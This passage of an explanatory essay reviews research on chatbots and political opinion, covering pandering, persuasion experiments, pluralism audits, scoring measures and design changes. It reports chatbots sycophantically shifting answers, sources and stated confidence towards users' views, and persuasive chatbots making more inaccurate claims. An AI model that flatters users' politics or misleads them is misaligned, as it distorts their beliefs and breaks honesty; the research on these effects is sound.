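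No humans took part in the conversations, however. In UnHerd (2026), the technologist James Rosen-Birch explains that Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users and gave half of them opinions from the survey data. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the user's starting opinion and 20% on the chatbot's answer. Rosen-Birch objects that the persuasion research cited for these weights tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and does not support a general shift of 20%.

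The formula also makes a moderating result very likely. If the chatbot panders to the camps at 3 and 7 by answering 4 to the lower camp and 6 to the upper one, the weighted averages are 3.2 and 6.8, so the gap falls from 4 to 3.6. If the chatbot repeats each user's own opinion, the gap stays at 4. The gap can grow only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users' initial opinions. The formula therefore rules out the sycophancy experiments' finding that a person can become more extreme after hearing new facts that support their own view.

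Burn-Murdoch's analysis is better evidence about chatbots than about their users. It suggests that popular models mostly give answers closer to the centre than hardliners' opinions are, even when the models have information about a user's politics.

*AI Pandering* (2026) seems to contradict this, although it also relied on simulated users. The researchers had language models play political characters in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The characters never stated their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the character's initial view. Depending on the character, it also recommended different news sources and expressed more or less confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for the most extreme characters.

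The same chatbot can show both pandering and moderation. Suppose it would normally answer 5, but answers 7 to a user who stands at 9. Its answer has moved two points towards the user, which counts as pandering, but is still two points closer to the centre than the user is, which counts as moderation. Only experiments with people can show whether a user at 9 would then move inwards to 8.6 or come away feeling that even the AI mostly agrees.

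A little evidence from real people suggests a shift in one political direction. In Luettgau and colleagues' trials, people who researched a topic came to agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The shift was almost the same with a chatbot as with a search engine, so it does not seem specific to chatbots. It could reflect a progressive slant in the available sources, or the progressive statements on those topics may have fitted the facts better.

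In the same team's survey after the 2024 election, 47% of people who had used chatbots for political information said the chatbots had influenced their perspective. Of those, 63% described the influence as liberal and 37% as conservative. People are not very reliable judges of what has influenced them, though, and the survey had no comparison group.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

The largest experiments tested how far a chatbot can change people's opinions when it is instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had set in advance. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

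The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and opponents by 26.5. Opponents moved further, as we would expect from the opening table when a chatbot pulls everyone towards a single position. A persuasive chatbot that everyone uses would therefore bring camps closer together while shifting the whole population in the direction its owner chose.

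Effects on voting were smaller where people already knew the candidates well. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. About two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

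Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that Lin and colleagues also found double-digit effects in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters probably had less firm opinions about that measure than about Trump. Together with the ranked-choice voting experiment, this suggests that a chatbot's lean matters most on questions people have thought little about. There are a great many such questions, and journalists and auditors give them less attention.

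Chatbots were persuasive mostly because of the number of factual claims they made. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values worked less well. Lin and colleagues found that their chatbots became far less persuasive when they could not use facts.

But the claims became less accurate as their number rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to emphasise information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. Waldron quotes David Rand, a senior author of both studies, who suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones.

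The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also stressed that neither study shows inaccurate information to be more convincing. A rule against false claims might therefore do little to reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence, and a chatbot can still mislead by presenting some true facts and leaving out others.

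In all three countries where Lin and colleagues ran experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. If each side relied on its own partisan chatbot, the two sides could come to disagree about facts as well as policies, and one would be worse informed than the other.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about its user, such as their initial opinion and reasons, made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, a smaller effect than many people had feared. But this doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless, because the models tailored their arguments for a fixed conclusion, while a sycophantic chatbot adapts its conclusion to the user.

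Participants in the persuasion experiments also could not pick a chatbot that shared their politics, as people can in ordinary life. If the camp at 3 used a chatbot that pulled towards 0 and the camp at 7 used one that pulled towards 10, the gap would grow to 4.6, just as it would with a single sycophantic chatbot. People who do try the other side's chatbot may not trust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased.

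### Beyond a single conversation

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after one conversation. Two also measured them again a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect in their experiment did. Both results are for a single conversation, so they don't show what happens to someone who asks a chatbot about politics every month for a year.

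How far repeated chatbot conversations shift a person's opinion depends on how the effect of each one fades. Suppose each monthly conversation moves a person one point in the same direction, and 40% of that point remains after a month. If the effect keeps fading at the same rate, the total levels off at about 1.7 points (1 divided by 0.6). If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total after twelve conversations is 5.4 points and still growing. Measuring opinions only once, a month after a conversation, would not show which pattern is correct. The tenth conversation may also move someone less than the first, since people may run out of new facts to hear.

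People in experiments are also often paid to take part, and they discuss subjects that researchers have chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily hold long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI. Outside experiments, friends and newspapers probably weaken the effect of any one conversation, while a chatbot's memory of its user could strengthen it.

Chatbots can affect political debate without changing the opinion of the person using them. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT increased ideological polarisation in political comments on Reddit, mainly because comments written with it tended to echo the view of the post they answered. Hostility and toxicity fell at the same time.

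Unlike the experiments, this evidence comes from real discussions, but it only covers what people post. Somebody who lets ChatGPT draft a reply may publish a stronger opinion than they hold. The fall in hostility may also reflect the model's polite style, and people could insult the other camp less but dislike it as much as before. Even so, other readers see only the comments, and a thread full of polite agreement gives them fewer opposing arguments.

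Field experiments could test the effect on opinions directly. Researchers writing in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, recruited over 1,000 people in early 2026 to study browsing and visits to websites. Participants installed a browser extension that, for two weeks, removed Google's AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and left them in place for the others. Adding questions about policy before and after the two weeks would show whether AI summaries change people's opinions when they choose their own searches.

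*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment comparing people who use a chatbot freely with people whose chatbot is instructed to give balanced perspectives. According to the proposal, neither of the two main mechanisms, moderation through discussion and sycophantic mirroring, has been adequately tested over the long term in everyday use. Such a study would also need to record the spread of opinions within each camp to detect narrowing as well as polarisation.

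## What would a duty to give diverse answers require?

A duty to give diverse answers would require companies that run answer engines to show people several of the positions held on a disputed question. The fairness doctrine similarly once required American broadcasters to present contrasting viewpoints on matters of public importance. The proposals for AI are still general principles, so whoever drafted a rule would have to decide which questions it covers, whose positions count and how to score an answer.

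### Multiplicity and pluralism audits

*Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* (Shur-Ofry, 2023) proposes that companies show users other options and narratives, or at least tell them that these exist, and encourage them to look further. One way to do this is "Multiplicity-by-Design", which builds the principle into the product. *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (Steigman, 2025) gives the examples of a notice that other answers are possible and a control for the model's "temperature", a setting that affects how varied its output is. The other way is "Second (AI) Opinions", which keeps several AI systems available so that people can compare their answers.

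Shur-Ofry argues that transparency rules are no substitute for a duty to give diverse answers. A user who asked about rent control would still have read only one answer, even if the company published everything about how its model arrived at it.

Her evidence comes from asking an early version of ChatGPT about historical figures, television series and food. Asked for notable people of the 19th century, it named Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria. This suggests that models favour what is popular in English, but none of the three topics is a political dispute. She has since argued in *Beyond Transparency* that Israel should make multiplicity a principle of its AI policy.

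A notice would be easy to add, but a tenant who read it wouldn't learn what the other views on rent control are. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, seems a poor fit for politics because the model may reword the same position or invent one nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a response can be diverse and still include viewpoints that the relevant population does not support.

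Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, go further and would require models to reflect several perspectives on contentious topics, as well as diverse sources. They worry that rules focused on accuracy push developers towards safe, mainstream answers. One result is a "consensus illusion", in which an answer gives one perspective and makes it seem that everybody shares it. They also briefly call for "pluralism audits" but don't specify what an auditor would test.

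An audit of a company is easier to specify than an audit of its answers. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, scores AI companies on how far the people affected can influence their decisions, using public evidence of participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability. A company could consult the public well and still run a chatbot that gives only one side of the rent control debate, but an auditor of answers could copy the way this index treats missing evidence. Suppose a company publishes evidence on four points out of ten and passes three of them. It scores 0.3 if the six gaps count as failures, 0.75 if the auditor ignores them and 0.9 if they count as passes. Mushkani recommends using the lowest figure for procurement, which seems right because ignoring the gaps would reward a company for publishing only good news.

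### Which questions, and whose positions?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible test for which questions a duty should cover. It calls an answer *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A duty could apply wherever a question has several reasonable answers and no correct one. It would then cover whether a city should adopt rent control, but not what year the city last had it.

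The "or" in the second definition is a problem because it lets a claim count as reasonable if enough people believe it, even when the evidence is against it. Sorensen and colleagues allow for further restrictions and warn that a badly drawn boundary could produce false balance. A drafter could use public support to determine which positions count on questions of value, and evidence on questions of fact. "Does rent control work?" involves both kinds of question, so a compliant answer would have to separate what studies find about rents and building from what people conclude about the policy.

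A published list of topics would be easier to enforce. A regulator could, for example, list every issue that parliament debated in the past year. But such a list would miss obscure policy questions, where the persuasion experiments suggest a chatbot's lean matters most.

The drafter must also decide whose positions count. If the rule refers to the public's positions, it has to specify which public. Wu and Bodhwani show why with an invented example, adapted here to rent control. Suppose tenants and landlords are equally numerous, and 80% of tenants but only 20% of landlords support a rent freeze. A model that reversed the two figures would still put overall support at the correct 50%, so an auditor who checked only the national total would miss the error.

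Experts could keep refuted claims out of the answers. But a panel of economists would probably list different positions from a panel of housing lawyers, so people would argue about who sits on the panel instead. Sorensen and colleagues add that relying on expert annotators may be hard to scale.

Using the positions of parties in parliament to decide which views an answer must include would be the simplest method to administer, because parties publish programmes and their seat numbers are public. But answers would leave out any view that no party has adopted, however many people hold it. The method also works badly on issues that divide parties internally, as assisted dying often does.

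### One answer or the whole service?

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, and each would create a different legal standard. Under *Overton pluralism*, a single answer contains all the reasonable positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each position as often as people in a chosen population hold it. Under *steerable pluralism*, a model faithfully takes up a particular perspective when someone asks for it.

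Suppose 45% of the public want strict rent control, 30% want none, 20% want mild limits on increases and 5% want the city to buy the flats. If 100 people ask about rent control, a distributional model could give 45 of them the case for strict control, 30 the case against any, and so on. The answers as a whole would match the spread of public opinion, but each person would have seen the case for only one position.

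Judging the whole service makes more sense for broadcasters than for chatbots. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy*, the European Court of Human Rights called for "diversity of overall programme content". A regular viewer of a channel will see many programmes, but few people ask a chatbot the same question many times. If the aim is for each person to encounter several positions, the duty has to apply to each answer, or at least to each conversation.

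A steerable standard would leave more to the user, who would have to know that a position exists before asking for it. Models also differ in what they will argue. *POW* (2025) mapped the political positions that models would and could present, and found that most models would not argue for authoritarian views or for views that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. But the range grew with successive versions of Meta's Llama, from Llama 2 to Llama 4.

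An auditor who sent only neutral questions from new accounts would probably overestimate the diversity of answers that regular users see. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims people had made in their own words. The models covered fewer of these claims when they had information about the user's beliefs. This is another example of sycophancy, so an audit should include users with a stated opinion or a stored profile.

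### Scoring an answer

The simplest measure is *coverage*, the share of accepted positions that appear in the answer:

coverage = accepted positions in the answer ÷ all accepted positions

A company could raise its coverage by listing every opinion it can think of. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with *validity*, which falls when an answer includes positions that are not on the accepted list:

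validity = accepted positions in the answer ÷ all positions in the answer

Neither measure takes account of how much space each position gets. *Entropy* does. If p is the share of the answer's space that a position receives, and ln is the natural logarithm, then

entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum covers all the positions in the answer. Entropy is 0 when one position gets all the space. With four positions, it reaches its maximum of 1.39 when each gets a quarter of the space.

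An auditor can also measure how far the answer's shares (p) are from the public's (q). One such measure, *total variation distance*, adds up the differences and halves the result:

distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

The table applies these measures to four invented answers about rent control. It lists the shares of space in the same order as the four positions above, which have the support of 45%, 30%, 20% and 5% of the public.

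| Answer | Shares of space (%) | Coverage | Entropy | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the two largest positions equally | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| B: all four, but mostly one | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| C: in proportion to the public | 45, 30, 20, 5 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| D: all four equally | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.25 |

Answer A scores lower than answer B on coverage because it leaves out the positions of a quarter of the public, while B scores lower on entropy because it tilts towards one side. A regulator who picks one of these measures is deciding which fault is worse, which is a political choice even though it looks technical.

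Answers C and D both cover every position and have higher entropy than A or B, but choosing between C and D is political too. D has the higher entropy because it gives the 5% who want the city to buy the flats as much space as the 45% who want strict control. A and D are equally far from public opinion, even though A leaves out two positions that D includes. A model can also be close to public opinion and still omit a position. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model's shares are only 0.1 away from the public's, yet it gives no weight to an answer that one person in ten chose.

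Entropy also doesn't depend on which position gets which share. If B gave its 85% to public purchase of the flats instead of strict control, its coverage and entropy would stay the same, and only the distance would rise, from 0.40 to 0.80. A company that wanted to promote a fringe position could therefore pass an audit that used only coverage and entropy.

The scores also depend on how the drafter divides up opinion. If the drafter split strict rent control into two positions, a freeze and a tight cap, the list would have five positions. Answer A could then cover three of the five, and its coverage would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 with no change to its text. Wu and Bodhwani similarly warn that under equal weighting, splitting a perspective in two can increase its influence. Lobby groups would have good reason to argue that their side holds several distinct positions.

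Coverage also depends on length. In a 100-word summary, 5% of the space is five words, which is enough to mention a position but not to give a reason for it. If a position counts as covered only when the answer gives a reason for it, answer B's coverage falls from 1.00 to 0.25, and answer C loses its smallest position. A rule would need to set a minimum for covering a position, which for very short summaries might be a link to a fuller answer.

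### Which measure suits which theory of democracy?

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with news recommenders, the software that selects articles for each reader. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) argued that different views of the media's role in a democracy lead to different criteria for the diversity people should encounter. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) developed this into a typology of recommenders.

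Helberger describes two roles for the media: giving citizens the information they need for political choices, and providing a forum where different ideas can meet. She notes that theories of democracy weigh these roles differently and that the roles can conflict. They certainly compete in a short AI summary, where every sentence about what studies found leaves less room for what tenants and landlords want.

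Under a liberal theory that puts the individual's own choices first, an answer engine might need only steerable pluralism and a notice that other views exist. A deliberative theory, in which citizens reason with one another before they decide, requires the engine to present each position with its reasons, which favours something like answer D. If the aim is to represent the public as it is, answer C is better.

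None of the measures in the table would satisfy an agonist. According to *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, liberal and deliberative theorists ask how people can resolve political conflict, whereas agonists believe conflict is permanent and should be made productive. An answer could cover all four positions on rent control perfectly but still hide the disagreement by blending them into a sensible-sounding compromise.

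There is not much evidence that diverse content changes citizens' attitudes or behaviour. *It ain't easy* reports an experiment in which 715 people read news with low, medium or high levels of alternative voices. The effects on policy support, tolerance and political participation were very small at best. The experiment used news rather than chatbots, and it was a one-off, so longer exposure might do more. For now, a duty is easier to justify as a way to give people access to other positions than as a way to make them more tolerant.

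### What the first benchmark found

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well chatbot answers cover different viewpoints. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented") out of 5.

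The models covered 39% of viewpoints on average, with a range of 35% to 41%. Answers that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 17%. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it, the models' average rose to 48%. But answers that satisfied only the largest group would have scored 52%, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that.

These results are probably less bad than they sound. An answer can mention a view without its holders feeling "mostly represented", so a coverage of 39% does not mean that the models left out 61% of opinions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisy, since people who share a viewpoint don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. For small groups, the problem is the number of raters. Each question had only about 60, so the score for a viewpoint that 5% of them held would depend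 on about three people.

The models' ranking depended on the subject of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 politically charged questions but was among the weakest on the other 45, which covered subjects such as work, religion and family. DeepSeek V3 did worst on the political questions and best on the others. A regulator would therefore have to choose a subject before naming the most pluralistic model. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

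The study lends some support to Shur-Ofry's idea of second opinions. A user who read the answers of all eight models would have seen 69% of the viewpoints, compared with 39% from one model. However, hardly anyone would consult eight models on a question about rents, and anyone who did would still miss nearly a third of the viewpoints.

The results also suggest that diversity and neutrality are different goals. On the political questions, models that covered more viewpoints tended to be the ones that people in an earlier study had considered more slanted. The correlation was −0.41 across only seven models, so it could easily be due to chance. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model can seem neutral because it gives one bland, centrist answer that leaves out other views. A law that required neutrality could encourage such answers.

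A model that will argue for a position when asked may not mention it unprompted. In *POW*, Llama 4 could present a wider range of views than earlier versions, but it scored slightly lower than Llama 3.3 on this benchmark.

### Who judges the answers?

One way to check whether an answer represents a view is to ask people who hold it, but a study with over a thousand participants is slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the participants' ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between Gemini's scores and the participants' scores.

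That figure overstates how well the judge agrees with people. In each test, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model and kept those of the other seven, so the two rankings shared most of their data. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people placed seventh and Gemini placed first. Many of the human scores were close together, so some differences in order are to be expected. Even so, a regulator could not safely rely on such a judge to fine a company.

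An audit's results also depend on the judge's instructions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge asked to estimate whether a user would feel the whole answer represents their view often favours one-sided answers. The researchers instead asked whether the answer contains at least one perspective that matches the user's. An audit that used the original question could penalise the diverse answers the law was meant to encourage.

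Automated judges also have trouble counting opinions. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in a text and misread passages where a writer concedes a point to the other side. An audit that relied on such models might count two phrasings of one argument as two positions. The most defensible arrangement is probably to have automated judges flag suspicious answers and people with different views on the issue make the final decision.

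### Is there an editorial decision to regulate?

Abiri and Towfigh (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Epistemic Subordination*. They argue that media diversity laws apply to the editorial choices of identifiable people, while generative AI has "no editorial gate to regulate and no discrete decision to review". Nobody at the AI company decides to leave tenants out of an answer about rent control. The answer comes from billions of numerical settings learned in training, and nobody can trace it back to particular texts.

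They argue that the harm arises during training. Majority languages and assumptions dominate the training text, so the majority's way of knowing becomes the default. Later adjustments change a model's answers without changing its underlying knowledge. As an example, they cite Google's Gemini, which produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers when instructed to generate diverse images. They conclude that the law should regulate how companies build models, including the choice of data, the methods of alignment (fitting a model to human values) and the architecture.

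But as the companies themselves describe these systems, building them involves many decisions. Companies train models on human ratings, write principles into the training process, give the finished model standing instructions and filter its answers. Their staff choose the raters' guidelines, the principles, the instructions and the filters. A rule could require companies to document those choices and test how they affect coverage.

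Google's AI Overviews answer contested questions with a yes or no far more often than its Gemini model does. A company can instruct its system to name the main positions on any disputed policy, and a regulator can read that instruction. If the model's training data contain little about a group, such as tenants' organisations, the company can also have the system search for that group's publications before it answers.

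Such instructions don't change the model's underlying knowledge. That matters less for a duty about answers than Abiri and Towfigh suggest, because people read what the model says. Their point is stronger for minority languages and cultures, where there may be few pages to retrieve and the model may describe a position only as outsiders see it. An answer could then name every position and still misrepresent some of them. Asking people who hold a view to rate the answer would help detect this.

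The objection is still a good reason for a rule not to treat a chatbot like a newspaper. An editor can explain why an article left something out, but a company often can't explain why a chatbot's answer did, and the same question may get a different answer five minutes later. Penalties for single answers would therefore depend partly on luck. A regulator could instead ask each question many times and require, for instance, that 90% of the answers cover every position on the list. Each answer would still have to be diverse, but the company would be liable only if too many fell short.

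Abiri and Towfigh also point out that one company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third deploy it. A duty to give diverse answers best fits the company that runs the product, since it normally controls the system prompt, the search and the filters. A company that uses someone else's model can't change the training data, but it can test the model before release and choose a different one if the answers are too narrow.

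## Which design changes widen the range of views people meet?

Answer engine companies can widen the range of views people meet at every step, from rewording the question to limiting what the system stores about the user. Researchers have tested these changes on three outcomes: exposure (which views people meet), attitudes (what they think about the issue) and hostility (how they feel about the other side). Success on one outcome is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, in the largest experiment on hostility, the chatbot that reduced it most simply agreed with the user.

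### Rewording the question

If someone types "why rent control fails", the system can search for "effects of rent control" instead, or run both searches. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested the reasoning behind this change in 21 studies with 9,906 people. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the search terms people wrote leaned one way, and these tended to match what they already believed. In the studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of people said they had chosen their words to confirm a belief.

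In one study, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime differed by about half a standard deviation, in the direction of the query. This happened even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view, so a brief caveat seems less effective than a neutral question.

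Leaving the correction to users works less well. A second search did not weaken the link between people's earlier and later beliefs about caffeine. In another study, people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and some had to consider how the opposite search might have changed their minds. This nearly halved the gap between the two groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale, though Scientific American described the effect of such prompts as small.

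In the most direct test of a neutral query, 751 people searched Google for the health effects of caffeine. Some used their own terms and others had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people who began one point apart ended about 0.64 points apart with their own terms and 0.55 with the neutral ones. The neutral query had a modest effect on attitudes, but on a topic few people tie to their identity. Leung and Urminsky expect weaker effects on polarised topics.

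Rewording queries can also give people something they did not ask for. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) found that slanted prompts strongly affect the accuracy of a model's answers, but also notes that a user may want only one side, such as a tenant preparing a speech for a debate. Showing the reworded query, with a way to undo it, would deal with most of this problem. Rewording queries consistently is harder. Leung and Urminsky saw Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turn "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did not do this for every query, and slanted questions about caffeine still produced slanted beliefs.

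### Finding opposing sources

A system can also keep the user's query and reserve some of the results for other positions. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that alternated between results for the user's own term and results for a neutral term. The 193 participants rated the mixed list just as useful and relevant as an ordinary one, and it changed their average belief about caffeine.

The system still has to choose which opposing views to fetch. Two people may oppose rent control equally strongly, one because it discourages building and the other because it limits property rights. A scale from "against" to "for" puts them in the same place. *How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026) compared such a scale with a method that records a separate stance on each of five concepts. For each of 63 people, the study's system used one or the other to choose five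 opinions about hunting from a collection of 364.

With the single scale, 53% of the opinions shown matched the participant's own overall position. The five-concept method covered 13.7 of the 15 possible combinations of concept and stance, compared with 11.0 for the single scale. Part of that gain is by design, because the method selected opinions that added new combinations.

Afterwards, participants tried to reconstruct one of the opinions they had read. They got 48.7% of its stances right with the five-concept method and 43.9% with the scale, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The difference between the methods was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a useful improvement. Participants did worst on concepts where they or the writer had taken no position. A tenant might similarly assume that every opponent of rent control also opposes housing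 benefit. An answer could prevent some of these mistakes by stating which questions a position leaves open.

### Several positions in one answer

The simplest way to get several positions into an answer is to instruct the model to include them. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask one of two chatbots how age affects mental abilities. One chatbot was instructed to give the most relevant answer, and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People rated the two chatbots' answers as equally useful and relevant. The balanced chatbot made its users' beliefs about ageing more positive by an average of 0.58 points, but a change in the average does not show that people who had disagreed moved closer together.

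Another option is to present each position through a separate AI persona, which would keep the disagreement visible. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes a screen where several personas answer side by side and users adjust how many there are and how much they differ. This is only a proposal, and tests of similar designs have had mixed results.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, compared a debate between AI personas with a simpler system that retrieved material for two stances, using eye tracking to record what people read. The debate did not significantly increase attention to opposing views or move people away from their prior beliefs, although it offered some protection against individual bias. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AIs had debated them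 than after hearing from a single AI adviser, even if they held strong beliefs beforehand. Debate may work better there because the claims were true or false, so one side could produce decisive evidence, whereas much of the dispute over rent control is not about claims of that kind.

Personas also give users more to do. *ConSearcher* (2026) built personas from members of online communities. Fifteen participants liked hearing from people with different backgrounds, but others were unsure which persona to consult, and some thought the personas were too personalised to be useful.

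In older work, a model writes one statement for a whole group. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that drafted a statement from people's individual opinions and revised it after they criticised the draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But a shared statement can narrow the range of opinion as well as reduce division, so this design is better suited to groups that need to reach a decision than to people who want to know the options.

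In *Agora* (2026), a related project, people practise finding consensus with AI personas based on real people's voices. Participants reported that they came to see opposing opinions as a product of someone's work, education or finances. They still dismissed views that seemed arbitrary, which suggests that people need to hear the reason for an opposing position, and perhaps the life story behind it, before they will take it seriously.

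### Chatbots that break with party expectations

An answer engine can also respond to an opinion with a counter-argument. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot that opposed people's views and found that it had only a weak effect on how one-sided their essays were. Two larger experiments also measured hostility.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment run in September 2025 with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant chose a political issue, wrote down their opinion and discussed it with GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other party, and to either agree or disagree with the participant.

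Hostility here is the difference between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, each measured on a scale from 0 to 100. It averaged 47.5 points before the conversation. The table shows the effects compared with those of a chatbot from the person's own party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Hostility | Satisfaction | Willingness to have more such discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
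| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The agreeing opponent worked mainly by making people 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. It also reduced the gap they saw between the parties' positions by 9.6 points, from an average of 49.5. The disagreeing ally worked mostly by making people 2.3 points cooler towards their own party. Both count as a fall in affective polarisation, but a policymaker who wants people to treat opponents better would presumably care only about the increased warmth towards the other party.

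The third result is less certain. The effect of the disagreeing opponent disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. Among Republicans, only the agreeing opponent had a significant effect. Because everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, some of the differences could also come from the agreeable ally making people more hostile.

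None of the conversations made people's own positions significantly more or less extreme. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the effects on hostility had disappeared. The only remaining effect was that people who had met the disagreeing ally saw a greater distance between themselves and their own party.

The chatbot that played an agreeing opponent endorsed what the participant had written, so it introduced no new position. People did learn that someone on the other side could share their view. A chatbot could convey this without pretending to be a Republican. For example, it could report that many Republican tenants support rent control, if surveys show that they do. Kim and colleagues regard the chatbot as a tool for studying how political contact works and do not propose it as a product.

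### Debating a chatbot

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked whether people should argue for their own view or play devil's advocate. Their preregistered experiment randomly assigned people to one of these roles on topics including postal voting and oil drilling. Of the 527 American participants, 469 argued with GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone. The chatbot always took the opposite side, and either debated to win or discussed the issue in search of common ground. Some participants could also earn a small bonus, which made no difference to hostility. The median conversation lasted 16 minutes.

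Among people who defended their own view, hostility towards those who disagreed with them fell by 0.34 standard deviations after debates and 0.27 after discussions, a difference that was not significant. Defending one's own view reduced hostility by 0.21 standard deviations more than playing devil's advocate did, and moved opinions 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side. The researchers had predicted that playing devil's advocate would reduce hostility more, because classroom studies favour it.

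A likely reason is that the chatbot took the opposite side, so people who defended their own opinion heard a fluent case against it, while devil's advocates heard one for what they already believed. Among devil's advocates, the friendlier discussion reduced hostility by 0.26 standard deviations more than debate did. About 17% of them never argued against the chatbot.

The comparison with essays is weaker because so few people wrote one. Among people defending their own view, the chatbot moved opinions 0.43 standard deviations further than writing an essay did. It also reduced hostility by 0.33 more, a difference just short of statistical significance. Across all conditions, the chatbot did not reduce hostility significantly more than writing an essay did.

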